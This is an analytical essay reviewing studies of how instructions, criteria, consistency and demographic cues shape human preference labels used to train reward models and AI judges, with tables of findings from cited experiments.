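In this test, people mostly didn't reward the added features, but a reward model can still learn to reward them from ordinary training data, where they occur alongside other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models, treating the labels as human choices. When only one response used a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. If responses with jargon also tended to be better in other ways, the reward model could have learned to reward the jargon too.

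The conditions may also have made people more careful than usual. Participants did at most three pairs per feature, and the pay allowed about four minutes for each, more than twice what Hosking and colleagues' annotators typically spent on scoring a pair. They also had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned them that they would not accept careless work. Someone who has to defend a choice can't easily write that the response was longer. The instructions named no criterion, but the shortcut was less tempting than it is in a job that pays for speed. (For vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited annotators separately.)

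Even rewriting doesn't isolate a feature perfectly. In the paper's example, the short version says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily" and cortisol levels. Much of this is padding, but the recommended duration might be useful to somebody planning to take up exercise.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

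All these experiments assume that annotators prefer one response and that the task reveals or distorts this preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators always have such a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that many people's answers to political questions change almost at random when they are asked again months later. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

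Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories. To illustrate them, they searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart on a scale of 1 to 100. They found 44:

| Category | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion behind the answer | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 25 |
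| Preference constructed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Artefact of measurement | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 1 |

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The neutral answer about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have thought of a different description each time. Such answers still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B 75% of the time can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. An answer from an annotator with no opinion at all carries no such information. An artefact comes from a fault in the measurement,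 such as a confusing question or an annotator who didn't read the response. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, and usually survives a change of wording or a gap of several weeks.

The counts don't show how common each category is, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed. They also assigned the categories by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting ended up under "no opinion". Some ratings may instead have changed because of the other responses shown. PRISM participants typically rated up to four responses to the same prompt, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower rating next to three warmer ones than next to three bad ones.

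Giving annotators the same task twice doesn't reveal whether they read the question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean that a response is informative, another that it is emotionally supportive, and a third that it tells the user what to do, and each may apply the same meaning every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in such cases, whereas a real difference in values might call for a model that adapts to different users.

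*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer the same response when asked again. Participants compared pairs of responses and chose the one they would prefer to receive, and ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Moving to "about the same" counted as a change, so chance agreement would be somewhat below 50%.

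#### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent annotators

The harm ratings mentioned earlier come from a dataset called PluriHarms. In those ratings, the more self-consistent half of annotators scored about 13 points higher, and filtering reversed 18.6% of majority labels. Both results depend on an indirect measure of consistency, since annotators didn't rate the same prompt twice.

Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the same annotator had rated. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. Dividing by the annotator's own variation accounts for people who give nearly everything a high rating, but annotators who distinguish between prompts within a theme can look inconsistent.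 For example, an annotator might give 10 to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods. Those ratings follow a sensible rule, but they vary widely within one theme. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks very consistent. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

To see how filtering annotators affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to combine the two comparisons, since 17 and 11 together make 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Removing the inconsistent half alone probably changed about 11% of the labels.

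Some labels would also change if Ghafouri and colleagues used a random half of the annotators, especially on borderline prompts, but they don't report how many. The choice of annotators clearly affects the labels, but it is less clear that the consistent half gave better ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### When choosing the longer answer is a bias

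Annotators prefer longer answers in many datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly human judgements favoured various traits, with positive scores for traits that people tended to choose. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in data from a chatbot arena, a site where users compare responses to their own prompts. Hosking and colleagues' annotators also gave longer responses higher scores, until repetition became a problem. The preference can appear even when annotators have a named criterion. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time.

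Annotators often seem to want length, or something that comes with it, so choosing longer responses doesn't by itself show that they are biased. The median response in Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM had only 57 words, and at that size another 30 words may well add a reason or an example. An annotator who is told to use whatever criteria seem important, and who chooses detailed answers because they like them, is following the instruction. If the requester wants something shorter, the fault lies with the instruction.

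Chen and colleagues found direct signs that preferred answer length is partly a matter of taste. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The effect of length on ratings also varied between people and was fairly stable for each person. The match between people's requests and their ratings suggests that length doesn't work only by fooling inattentive readers.

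Annotators may still be using length as a shortcut. The same participants had earlier rated how important it was for an AI to be factual and informative, averaging 88.7 out of 100. Someone who wants accurate information but has no time to check it may treat a long answer as a sign of knowledge. This would be a bias by the annotator's own standard, because they would choose differently after checking. The same person can both like detail and habitually trust long answers, and either would lead them to choose the longer answer.

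Treating a real preference as a bias can make reward models agree less with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the added feature was always labelled the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people had liked the lists and the retraining made the models score them lower.

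Leaving the criterion open can also work well when the annotators are experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model produced legal work at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged it in two ways. When they simply chose the better of two documents, they matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against detailed rubrics, the scores matched that order 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, and the work took more than twice as long. If the better documents were also longer, length may have helped the lawyers choose, but experts using an unwritten standard can evidently recognise quality that a written one misses.

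#### A design that would separate the two

Rewritten pairs are a good start because they vary length while keeping the content roughly constant, but they can't show why somebody prefers the longer version. To find out, researchers would also have to randomly assign annotators to different instructions for the same pairs. One group could get an open instruction, and another could be told to ignore length unless the extra words add something useful. If the second group still favoured padded answers, length would be biasing their judgements even though they were trying to ignore it.

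If the preference for longer answers disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret. Annotators might have liked longer answers and set that taste aside, or the instruction might have made them notice a careless habit. Varying the effort needed to check answers would help distinguish these explanations. Half of each group could see the facts already verified and any padding marked. Annotators who had used length as a stand-in for accuracy should then rely on it less, while those who enjoy fuller answers should still choose them.

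None of these studies used the full design, and few varied the instruction. For each feature they tested on the crowdwork site Prolific, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave everyone the same instruction. Yeh and colleagues added new answer options but had no comparison group without them. Yang and colleagues compared rubrics against open choices, but this changed the form of the task as well as the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people and worded one question two ways, asking how much they liked an answer and how much they preferred it, but reported results only for reworded prompts.

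Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators check each response against a list of errors and then give it an overall score. For almost every error, these scores were more closely related to the error marks than were the scores from a group that had no list. The researchers conclude that the list changed what annotators paid attention to. That may be right, but the annotators who used the list supplied both the error marks and their own overall scores, so a bad first impression of a response could have affected both.

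The average scores give another hint, one that doesn't depend on matching scores to error marks. Annotators without the list of errors rated Falcon 40B slightly higher than another model, MPT 30B, at 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had checked for errors rated MPT higher, at 3.77 to 3.66, and MPT's responses had fewer errors of most kinds, though not fewer factual mistakes. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't test whether they could be due to chance. If they are real, checking for errors changed which model came first.

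## Stating the criteria, and what that fixes

Before writing criteria more specific than "choose the better response", a requester has to decide what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own views and treats the differences between them as information. Prescriptive annotation requires annotators to apply the requester's written standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a single content policy needs prescriptive ones.

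If two annotators apply the same written standard and give different labels, either one of them has misapplied it or the standard has a gap, and the requester can find out which and fix it. If they were giving their own views instead, the different labels may reflect a real difference of opinion or a slip, and the requester can't tell which from the labels alone.

Descriptive annotation needs many annotators for each item, and they must resemble the population of interest. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. Prescriptive annotation needs someone who knows the subject well enough to write the guidelines, and annotators with enough time to learn them and look things up.

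Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is to do neither, because the labels then record neither a range of views nor one consistent standard. Two of the 11 abusive-language datasets they reviewed did neither. One gave annotators 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but these included using a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to decide what was problematic. Instructions for comparing AI responses also vary. Lambert's were descriptive, NVIDIA's long guidelines are mostly prescriptive, and an annotator could read InstructGPT's either way.

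### Three instructions for the same 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the instructions, which is rare in this field. They randomly assigned 60 UK crowdworkers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not.

The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set personal feelings aside. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members because they belong to it.

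| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The agreement percentages are fairly high even where kappa is low because much of the agreement could be due to chance. The published figures imply that each group gave its more common answer about 80% of the time, so the groups would agree on about two-thirds of the posts by chance alone.

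The third group had the formal question and a definition, but agreed no more than people who were giving their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. This suggests that most of the improvement in agreement didn't come from the formal question making people think of hate speech as something with criteria. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. A requester who writes a one-line definition of "harmful" may therefore believe they have set a standard when they have actually collected annotators' personal opinions.

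The third group's prompt, as printed, also left out the request to set personal feelings aside, so it differed from the second group's in two ways. That one-sentence request seems unlikely to account for much of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78, but the experiment can't rule it out.

The gap would also be smaller on an ordinary sample of posts, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. People tend to agree about clear cases of hate speech even with minimal guidelines, so there is less disagreement for a guideline to reduce.

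High agreement shows that annotators could understand the guidelines and apply them in the same way, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well. A rule that any post containing a slur is hateful would probably produce very high agreement, but it would also catch people who quote abuse to report it. By majority vote, the earlier annotators had labelled exactly half of these 200 posts hateful. The guided group used one label about 83% of the time, so its members must have departed from the earlier labels on at least about a third of the posts. The other two groups did so nearly as often, and kappa doesn't show which labels are better.

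### Changing the question, or training people in a rule

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, which had a known standard to measure against. Participants learned a simple driving game in which a van moves around a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. The van loses one point for an ordinary move, gains one for each coin it picks up, and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long.

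The researchers tried to steer these choices towards one of two rules. Under the first, the better route is the one that has scored more points so far. Under the second, it is the one that reflects better decisions, meaning that it gives up less of the best final score the van could still have reached. A route that stops for a coin and drives away from the destination can win under the first rule and lose under the second. Everybody had learned the points system, so the researchers could work out which route each rule favoured and count how often people chose it:

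| What changed | Rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Better decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Training in the rule | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Better decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Better decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Figures shown on screen | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
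| | Better decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |

In the first experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Changing the question to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices about ten percentage points towards the points rule. Changing it to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect, perhaps because people were already choosing mostly on that basis.

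Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to steer people towards a third rule, about expected outcomes. Its clearest effect was to move them towards the rule about good decisions. The researchers had chosen their main questions by voting among themselves on which seemed most likely to work. Most requesters probably choose theirs the same way, but only the experiment showed which questions worked.

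Training had larger effects. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, saw a worked example, and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. The question they answered also named the quantity, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so the figures show the combined effect of training and an explicit question.

The new game replaced the van with a spaceship and used different point values. Training carried over to it for the points rule but not for the decisions rule. The researchers suspect that participants trained in the decisions rule were tired after learning a harder calculation and then a second game. They did report more trouble concentrating than the other group (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations. They also agreed more with their rule than the other group did with theirs (6.6 to 4.8), so they evidently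 didn't do worse because they objected to it.

The last pair of results in the table may be the most surprising. The researchers displayed each route's figures beside it but never told participants to use them, and participants used them anyway. This isn't a practical way to collect real preferences, because researchers would need to know the scores in advance, but it suggests that a number on an annotator's screen can work as a criterion even if no instruction mentions it.

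Following a rule did not always make the data more useful, either. When the researchers tried to learn the game's scoring system from the choices of people trained in the points rule, the results were comparatively poor. They attribute this to the rule itself, because quite different scoring systems can fit the same choices.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Except in the last experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants in the main question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. The two rules differ only when people judge part of a longer sequence of actions. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most comparisons used to train language models involve a single response, where the difference largely disappears. Their results make it plausible that rewording a question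 would change which AI responses people choose, but don't show by how much.

### Ways of writing criteria down

Requesters combine several methods and rarely test them separately. The NVIDIA guidelines that Wang and colleagues published use most of these methods.

The first way to state the criteria is to have annotators rate each quality separately, with a description of what each score means. On NVIDIA's scale for complexity of language, for instance, a response scores 1 if a child under six could understand it and 5 if following it takes postgraduate knowledge. Because the ratings are separate, a response can be entirely wrong and still count as succinct. Annotators also tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information, repetition or an unjustified refusal.

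Rating each criterion separately keeps information that a single overall choice discards. If a requester later decides that accuracy should count double, they can recalculate the result from the ratings, but with only overall choices they would need a new round of annotation. Separate ratings don't guarantee independent judgements, though, because an assertive tone can lead people to miss mistakes even when they are asked only about facts.

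The guidelines set priorities for cases where the qualities conflict. They also tie the strength of a preference to the ratings, so "much better" requires a gap of at least two points in overall helpfulness. Padding counts against clarity, and an answer too short to cover the question counts against completeness. If two responses still seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one, which is the opposite of what people often do without instructions.

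Annotators' written reasons give some idea of how well this worked. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that about 49% referred to correctness, about the same share to coherence, and 31% to length or detail. Some of the references to length or detail are probably legitimate, because "detailed" can mean that a response covered more of the question. But 31% is still a large share for a quality meant mainly to break ties.

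The company managing the annotators may also affect their judgements. Annotators managed by Scale AI, who judged the general, science and coding prompts, tended to call one response clearly better. Those managed by Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, explicitly or otherwise, but note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

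#### A scoring guide for each prompt

General guidelines can't say what a good answer to a particular question contains. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, therefore had annotators with legal training write a scoring guide for each query in a set of Chinese legal tasks, based on a reference answer. One query asks what an agency should do if a company doesn't pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The guide lists three points:

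- The agency should send a written demand stating the amount, the method of payment and the deadline.
- It should add 3% of the fine for each day of delay, up to the amount of the original fine.
- If the company neither challenges the decision in time nor complies, the agency should apply to a court within three months.

The preferred response gives the 3% rate and the cap. The rejected response is well organised and sounds competent, but it states only that the agency may add a daily charge of up to "a specified proportion". An annotator without the guide could easily have preferred it.

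A language model scored most of the responses against the guides, and fixed rules scored the rest. The researchers then selected pairs with a clear gap in scores, and law students checked them. The students were to judge mainly by the guide, but could depart from it if the responses were close and one contained a serious professional error. They could also report a guide that seemed wrong. These exceptions are sensible because a guide written in advance will sometimes miss what matters. That can make judgements worse, as it did for the lawyers mentioned earlier, who identified the better document less often with a detailed rubric than without one.

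A second student checked about 5% of the pairs and agreed with the first on 79% of them. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the guides work, but no group judged the same pairs without the guides, so their effect on agreement is unknown. Agreement was highest for legal drafting, at 96%, but there the students could also read the scoring model's reasons, and they may have agreed partly because they had read the same argument. The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs in the final benchmark. Few requesters could spend that long on each pair in a large training set.

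Drafting the guides with a language model costs less. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had a model draft notes on each pair of responses in an existing dataset, including what the user seemed to want, how controversial the choice was, and a guideline for making it. Human annotators corrected the notes for the pairs they verified. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The pairs already had labels, so a model shown which response won may write a guideline that justifies the old choice. Annotators could catch this by editing carefully, but a tired one may well accept a draft that sounds reasonable.

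#### Ways out, written reasons and pilot rounds

A "cannot judge" option stops annotators from inventing a preference. NVIDIA's annotators can choose "Neither response is valid" if both are so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, and Wang and colleagues drop any pair for which at least one annotator chooses it. This keeps arbitrary choices between two bad answers, which Yeh and colleagues suspected in Anthropic's dataset, out of the data. But the reward model is then never trained to tell which of two bad answers is less bad, although it may have to score such pairs when it is used in training.

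How often people choose "can't tell" may partly depend on the instructions they were given. In the driving game, participants without training chose it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for those trained in the points rule and 9 for those trained in the decisions rule. Some of the untrained participants' indecision evidently came from not knowing what to look for.

Written reasons let a requester check whether annotators used the stated criteria. NVIDIA asks annotators to explain each preference in 10 to 50 words, and the helpfulness of each response in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response. An annotator who cites accuracy may have chosen the rating for another reason, but a requester can easily spot an explanation that contradicts the rating.

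Even a careful author can't foresee how annotators will read a guideline, so some requesters run pilot rounds. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, hired experts at $250 an hour to judge AI responses to questions about images. In early rounds, some annotators marked responses down over details that no one could determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Responses that contained no error but said almost nothing, such as describing a detailed image as "a photo of a person", posed the opposite problem.

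The researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions, and explained what these meant for images, reasoning and factual knowledge. The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. The rate of non-disagreement about which response was better rose from 63% to 75%.

Unlike the first two experiments, this one used AI responses, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so annotators may also have improved with practice. The new instructions clarified the question but also changed it, because telling people to ignore minor errors removes some of the hardest decisions. That may suit a benchmark, but a developer who wants a model to avoid minor errors would get higher agreement and less useful labels.

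### Whether finer guidelines help AI judges

AI judges now make many of these comparisons, and the evidence on whether the same advice applies to them is mixed. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model several sets of instructions for judging responses. They trained a smaller model on each resulting set of preferences and averaged its scores on five benchmarks.

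| Instruction to the AI judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Score one response at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Compare two responses, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Compare, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Compare, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Compare, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

General guidelines made almost no difference, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered the score by 0.9. He and colleagues conclude that a checklist narrows what the judge considers, and that simple prompts make better use of its own judgement. They may be right, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Language models had written the detailed guidelines, so the drop may come from flaws in those guidelines rather than from detail itself. The experiment involved no human annotators, who may need a written standard more than a model that has already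 learned a fairly uniform one.

Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark helps to separate these explanations. They tested AI judges in three ways: with no extra help, after writing their own scoring guide for the query, and with the reference answer. These are the percentages of pairs on which five of the judges chose the preferred response:

| AI judge | No help | Own scoring guide | Reference answer |
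|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 78.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Writing a guide first did little for four judges and made Kimi K2.5 much worse. The reference answer helped all five. Huang and colleagues suggest that guides written by models tend to be generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that the judge would have applied anyway. A reference answer supplies information the judge may lack, such as the 3% rate.

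Part of that improvement, however, comes from how the benchmark was built. The people who wrote the scoring guides based them on the reference answers, and those guides largely determined which response counted as better. A judge that sees the reference answer therefore also sees the basis for the label. Even so, the results suggest that a reasonable test for any guideline, whether for people or models, is whether it contains something the reader wouldn't already have thought of.

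### Objections to explicit criteria

Annotators may copy more from a guideline's worked examples than the requester intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after seeing examples in their instructions, and they often repeated patterns from those examples. Models trained on these datasets struggled with questions that didn't fit the patterns.

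Annotators choosing between two finished responses have less room for imitation than those crowdworkers, who were writing, but they could still learn the wrong lesson. If the better response in every worked example happens to use a list, some annotators will start to look for lists. Requesters can reduce this risk by picking examples in which the better response sometimes has such incidental features and sometimes lacks them. NVIDIA's football example helps here because it discourages annotators from simply counting errors. A requester could also give two groups different examples and see whether their choices diverge.

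A second objection to separate ratings is that dividing one judgement into several can change the answer even if the criteria stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman, Beck and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. One version had both questions on the same screen, while others split them up. The versions produced considerably different shares of hateful and offensive labels, and models trained on those labels differed in performance and in their predictions.

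This is a problem for anyone who assumes that five ratings are just a more detailed version of one choice. The single question also has a layout that may influence the answer, so the problem is no reason to go back to it. A requester can test a few layouts on a small sample and avoid pooling labels from different ones. In a task like NVIDIA's, they could ask some annotators for their overall choice before the ratings and others afterwards. If the two groups' choices differed, rating would be affecting the preference.

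The most serious objection to explicit criteria is that they impose the designer's view, as they are meant to. In the driving game, people trained in the points rule followed it in about three-quarters of their choices, even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7. Those choices would be very misleading as evidence of what people like. On a subject such as hate speech, the people who write the standard may also overlook the views of minorities, including those the speech targets.

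Röttger and colleagues reply that a written standard is at least visible, so others can examine and dispute it. An undefined "better" also reflects somebody's standards, but nobody can look them up. This reply is good when the requester publishes the guidelines, as NVIDIA did, but weaker when they stay private. Röttger and colleagues' own example of a detailed standard, a 300-page set of rules for Facebook's moderators, became public because a whistleblower shared it.

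A published standard can still be unfair, so it matters who helps to write it. When a developer wants to know whether users find a joke funny or a reply condescending, the guidelines shouldn't prescribe an answer, because the developer needs annotators' own reactions. The same project can ask annotators to judge factual accuracy by a written standard and tone by their own opinion, as long as it tells them which to use for each question and records the two kinds of answer separately.

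## Showing annotators the demographic group of the person they judge

Even a detailed written standard doesn't control everything an annotator takes into account. In the driving game, people used figures on the screen although nobody had told them to. Some screens also show a demographic cue, which is information that states or implies the demographic group of the person who wrote a text or appears in a picture. A requester can state the group outright, for example by labelling a post's author as Black, or imply it through a name, a profile photo or a note about the author's dialect. Priming occurs when the cue brings the person's group to mind and this influences the judgement.

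### Tweets with and without the author's likely race

Many African Americans speak or write in African American English. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran both sentences through Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic language. It gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Crowdworkers who saw only the text had labelled the tool's training data. A model that the researchers trained on a public set of labelled tweets also flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of White users.

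Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would judge such tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They collected five annotations for each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, with different workers from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk in each. The control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw which dialect an AI system thought it was in, and 81 saw the author's likely race, such as "likely Black/African American". Everyone answered whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the answers for tweets in African American English:

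| Question | Cue | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| | Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you? | None | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| | Likely race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either cue. The average for "offensive to you" fell significantly only with the race cue, from 0.33 to 0.25.

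### Whether the cue corrected a bias

Sap and colleagues present the cues as a way to reduce racial bias. They argue that whether words are offensive depends partly on who says them, which annotators can't tell from the text alone. An accurate cue gives annotators this information, and they use it to understand the words better. If all of this is true, the lower ratings are also more accurate.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are the clearest case of language whose harm depends on the speaker. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) created posts by inserting different slurs into 109 tweets by non-binary users. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and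 82.4% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

Part of that gap follows from the instructions. The written definition counted attacking or stereotyping a minority as harm only when the author was an outsider, but counted making someone reasonably fear injury as harm whoever the author was. Annotators therefore needed to know the author's group to apply the definition. The experiment shows how much such a standard depends on giving annotators that information, but it doesn't show that everyone should adopt the standard.

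Annotators who know the author's group can still disagree about how to judge a post. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities about 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author were an insider, and if the author were an outsider. For two of the slurs, they tended to report fewer posts by insiders. But they agreed little about which posts to report, with Krippendorff's alpha no higher than 0.20 for insider authors and 0.25 for outsiders. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but there may be no single insider view that annotators could infer from the author's group.

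Text alone sometimes reveals the author's group. In more than half of Dorn and colleagues' posts, both annotators thought the wording showed that the author belonged to the group being discussed. One post, for example, said "some of us are actually really dumb". Sap and colleagues' control group could see the words that the software had used to identify the dialect, so a worker who knew African American English might have recognised it without a label. Other workers mainly needed to learn what the words meant, which the author's race doesn't explain.

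The accuracy of the cue is doubtful too. The software, trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race, inferred dialect from a tweet's words. Among Twitter users who had reported their race, its estimates correlated only weakly (0.21) with being African American. This is partly because Black users don't write every tweet in the dialect, and the correlation doesn't show how many of the labelled authors were Black. But a guess based on the tweet's own words adds no independent evidence about who wrote it. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, also warn that such software may have learned stereotypes from its training data, and that people can imitate a dialect to defame a group.

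#### Other explanations for the lower ratings

The biggest problem is that the instructions changed along with the cue. Workers in both cue groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with examples of words that are harmless in African American English. A screenshot of the race group's instructions shows worked examples with the author's race beside the correct answer. Both examples by Black authors are marked "not toxic", while most of those by White authors are marked "toxic". The instructions also warned that workers whose responses were very different from "what we're looking for" might get less work in future. A worker could have concluded that the researchers wanted lower toxicity ratings for Black authors.

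Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Mechanical Turk workers often have experience with studies on racial bias, according to *Juror decision-making and biracial targets*, and may guess the purpose of another one. A worker who did could answer "no" about a tweet they still found offensive.

About 75% of the workers were White. Research reviewed in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people's race, gender and politics affect how readily they notice harmful speech or racism. A mostly White pool may be more likely to misread the dialect, and perhaps also more worried about seeming racist, so a different pool might respond differently to the cue. A few people could also have strongly influenced the averages, because the race group's 81 workers supplied roughly 6,750 annotations, about 83 each.

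Results for different kinds of tweets would help distinguish these explanations. If workers used race as context, they should have stopped flagging harmless dialect words but continued to flag threats and abuse. If they were being lenient towards Black authors, they should have flagged both less often. Sap and colleagues sampled tweets from several categories of toxicity, but published only combined figures for African American English and didn't report how the cues affected ratings of other tweets.

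There was also no independent correct answer for each tweet. The researchers assumed that tweets in one dialect are, on average, no more toxic than tweets in another. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a particular tweet is offensive. The lower rating is surely better for a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday". The experiment shows that a label, an explanation and some examples together lowered the ratings across the whole sample, but not how much the label contributed or how many of the changes were improvements.

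### Popular tags and stereotyped descriptions

Annotators may also stereotype a person based on their group. Psychologists have found that people tend to use general terms, such as "professional and clean-cut", to describe someone who fits their expectations, and concrete terms, such as "served a drink", to describe someone who doesn't. The general description suggests a lasting trait, while the concrete one may describe only a moment.

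Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, tested whether the design of a task could strengthen this tendency. Mechanical Turk workers described photos of smiling bartenders, firefighters and police officers in uniform. Each profession had four photos, one each of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. Half of the tasks also displayed "smile", "strong" and "clever" as "popular tags" for the photo. Otterbacher had made the tags up and used the same three for every photo.

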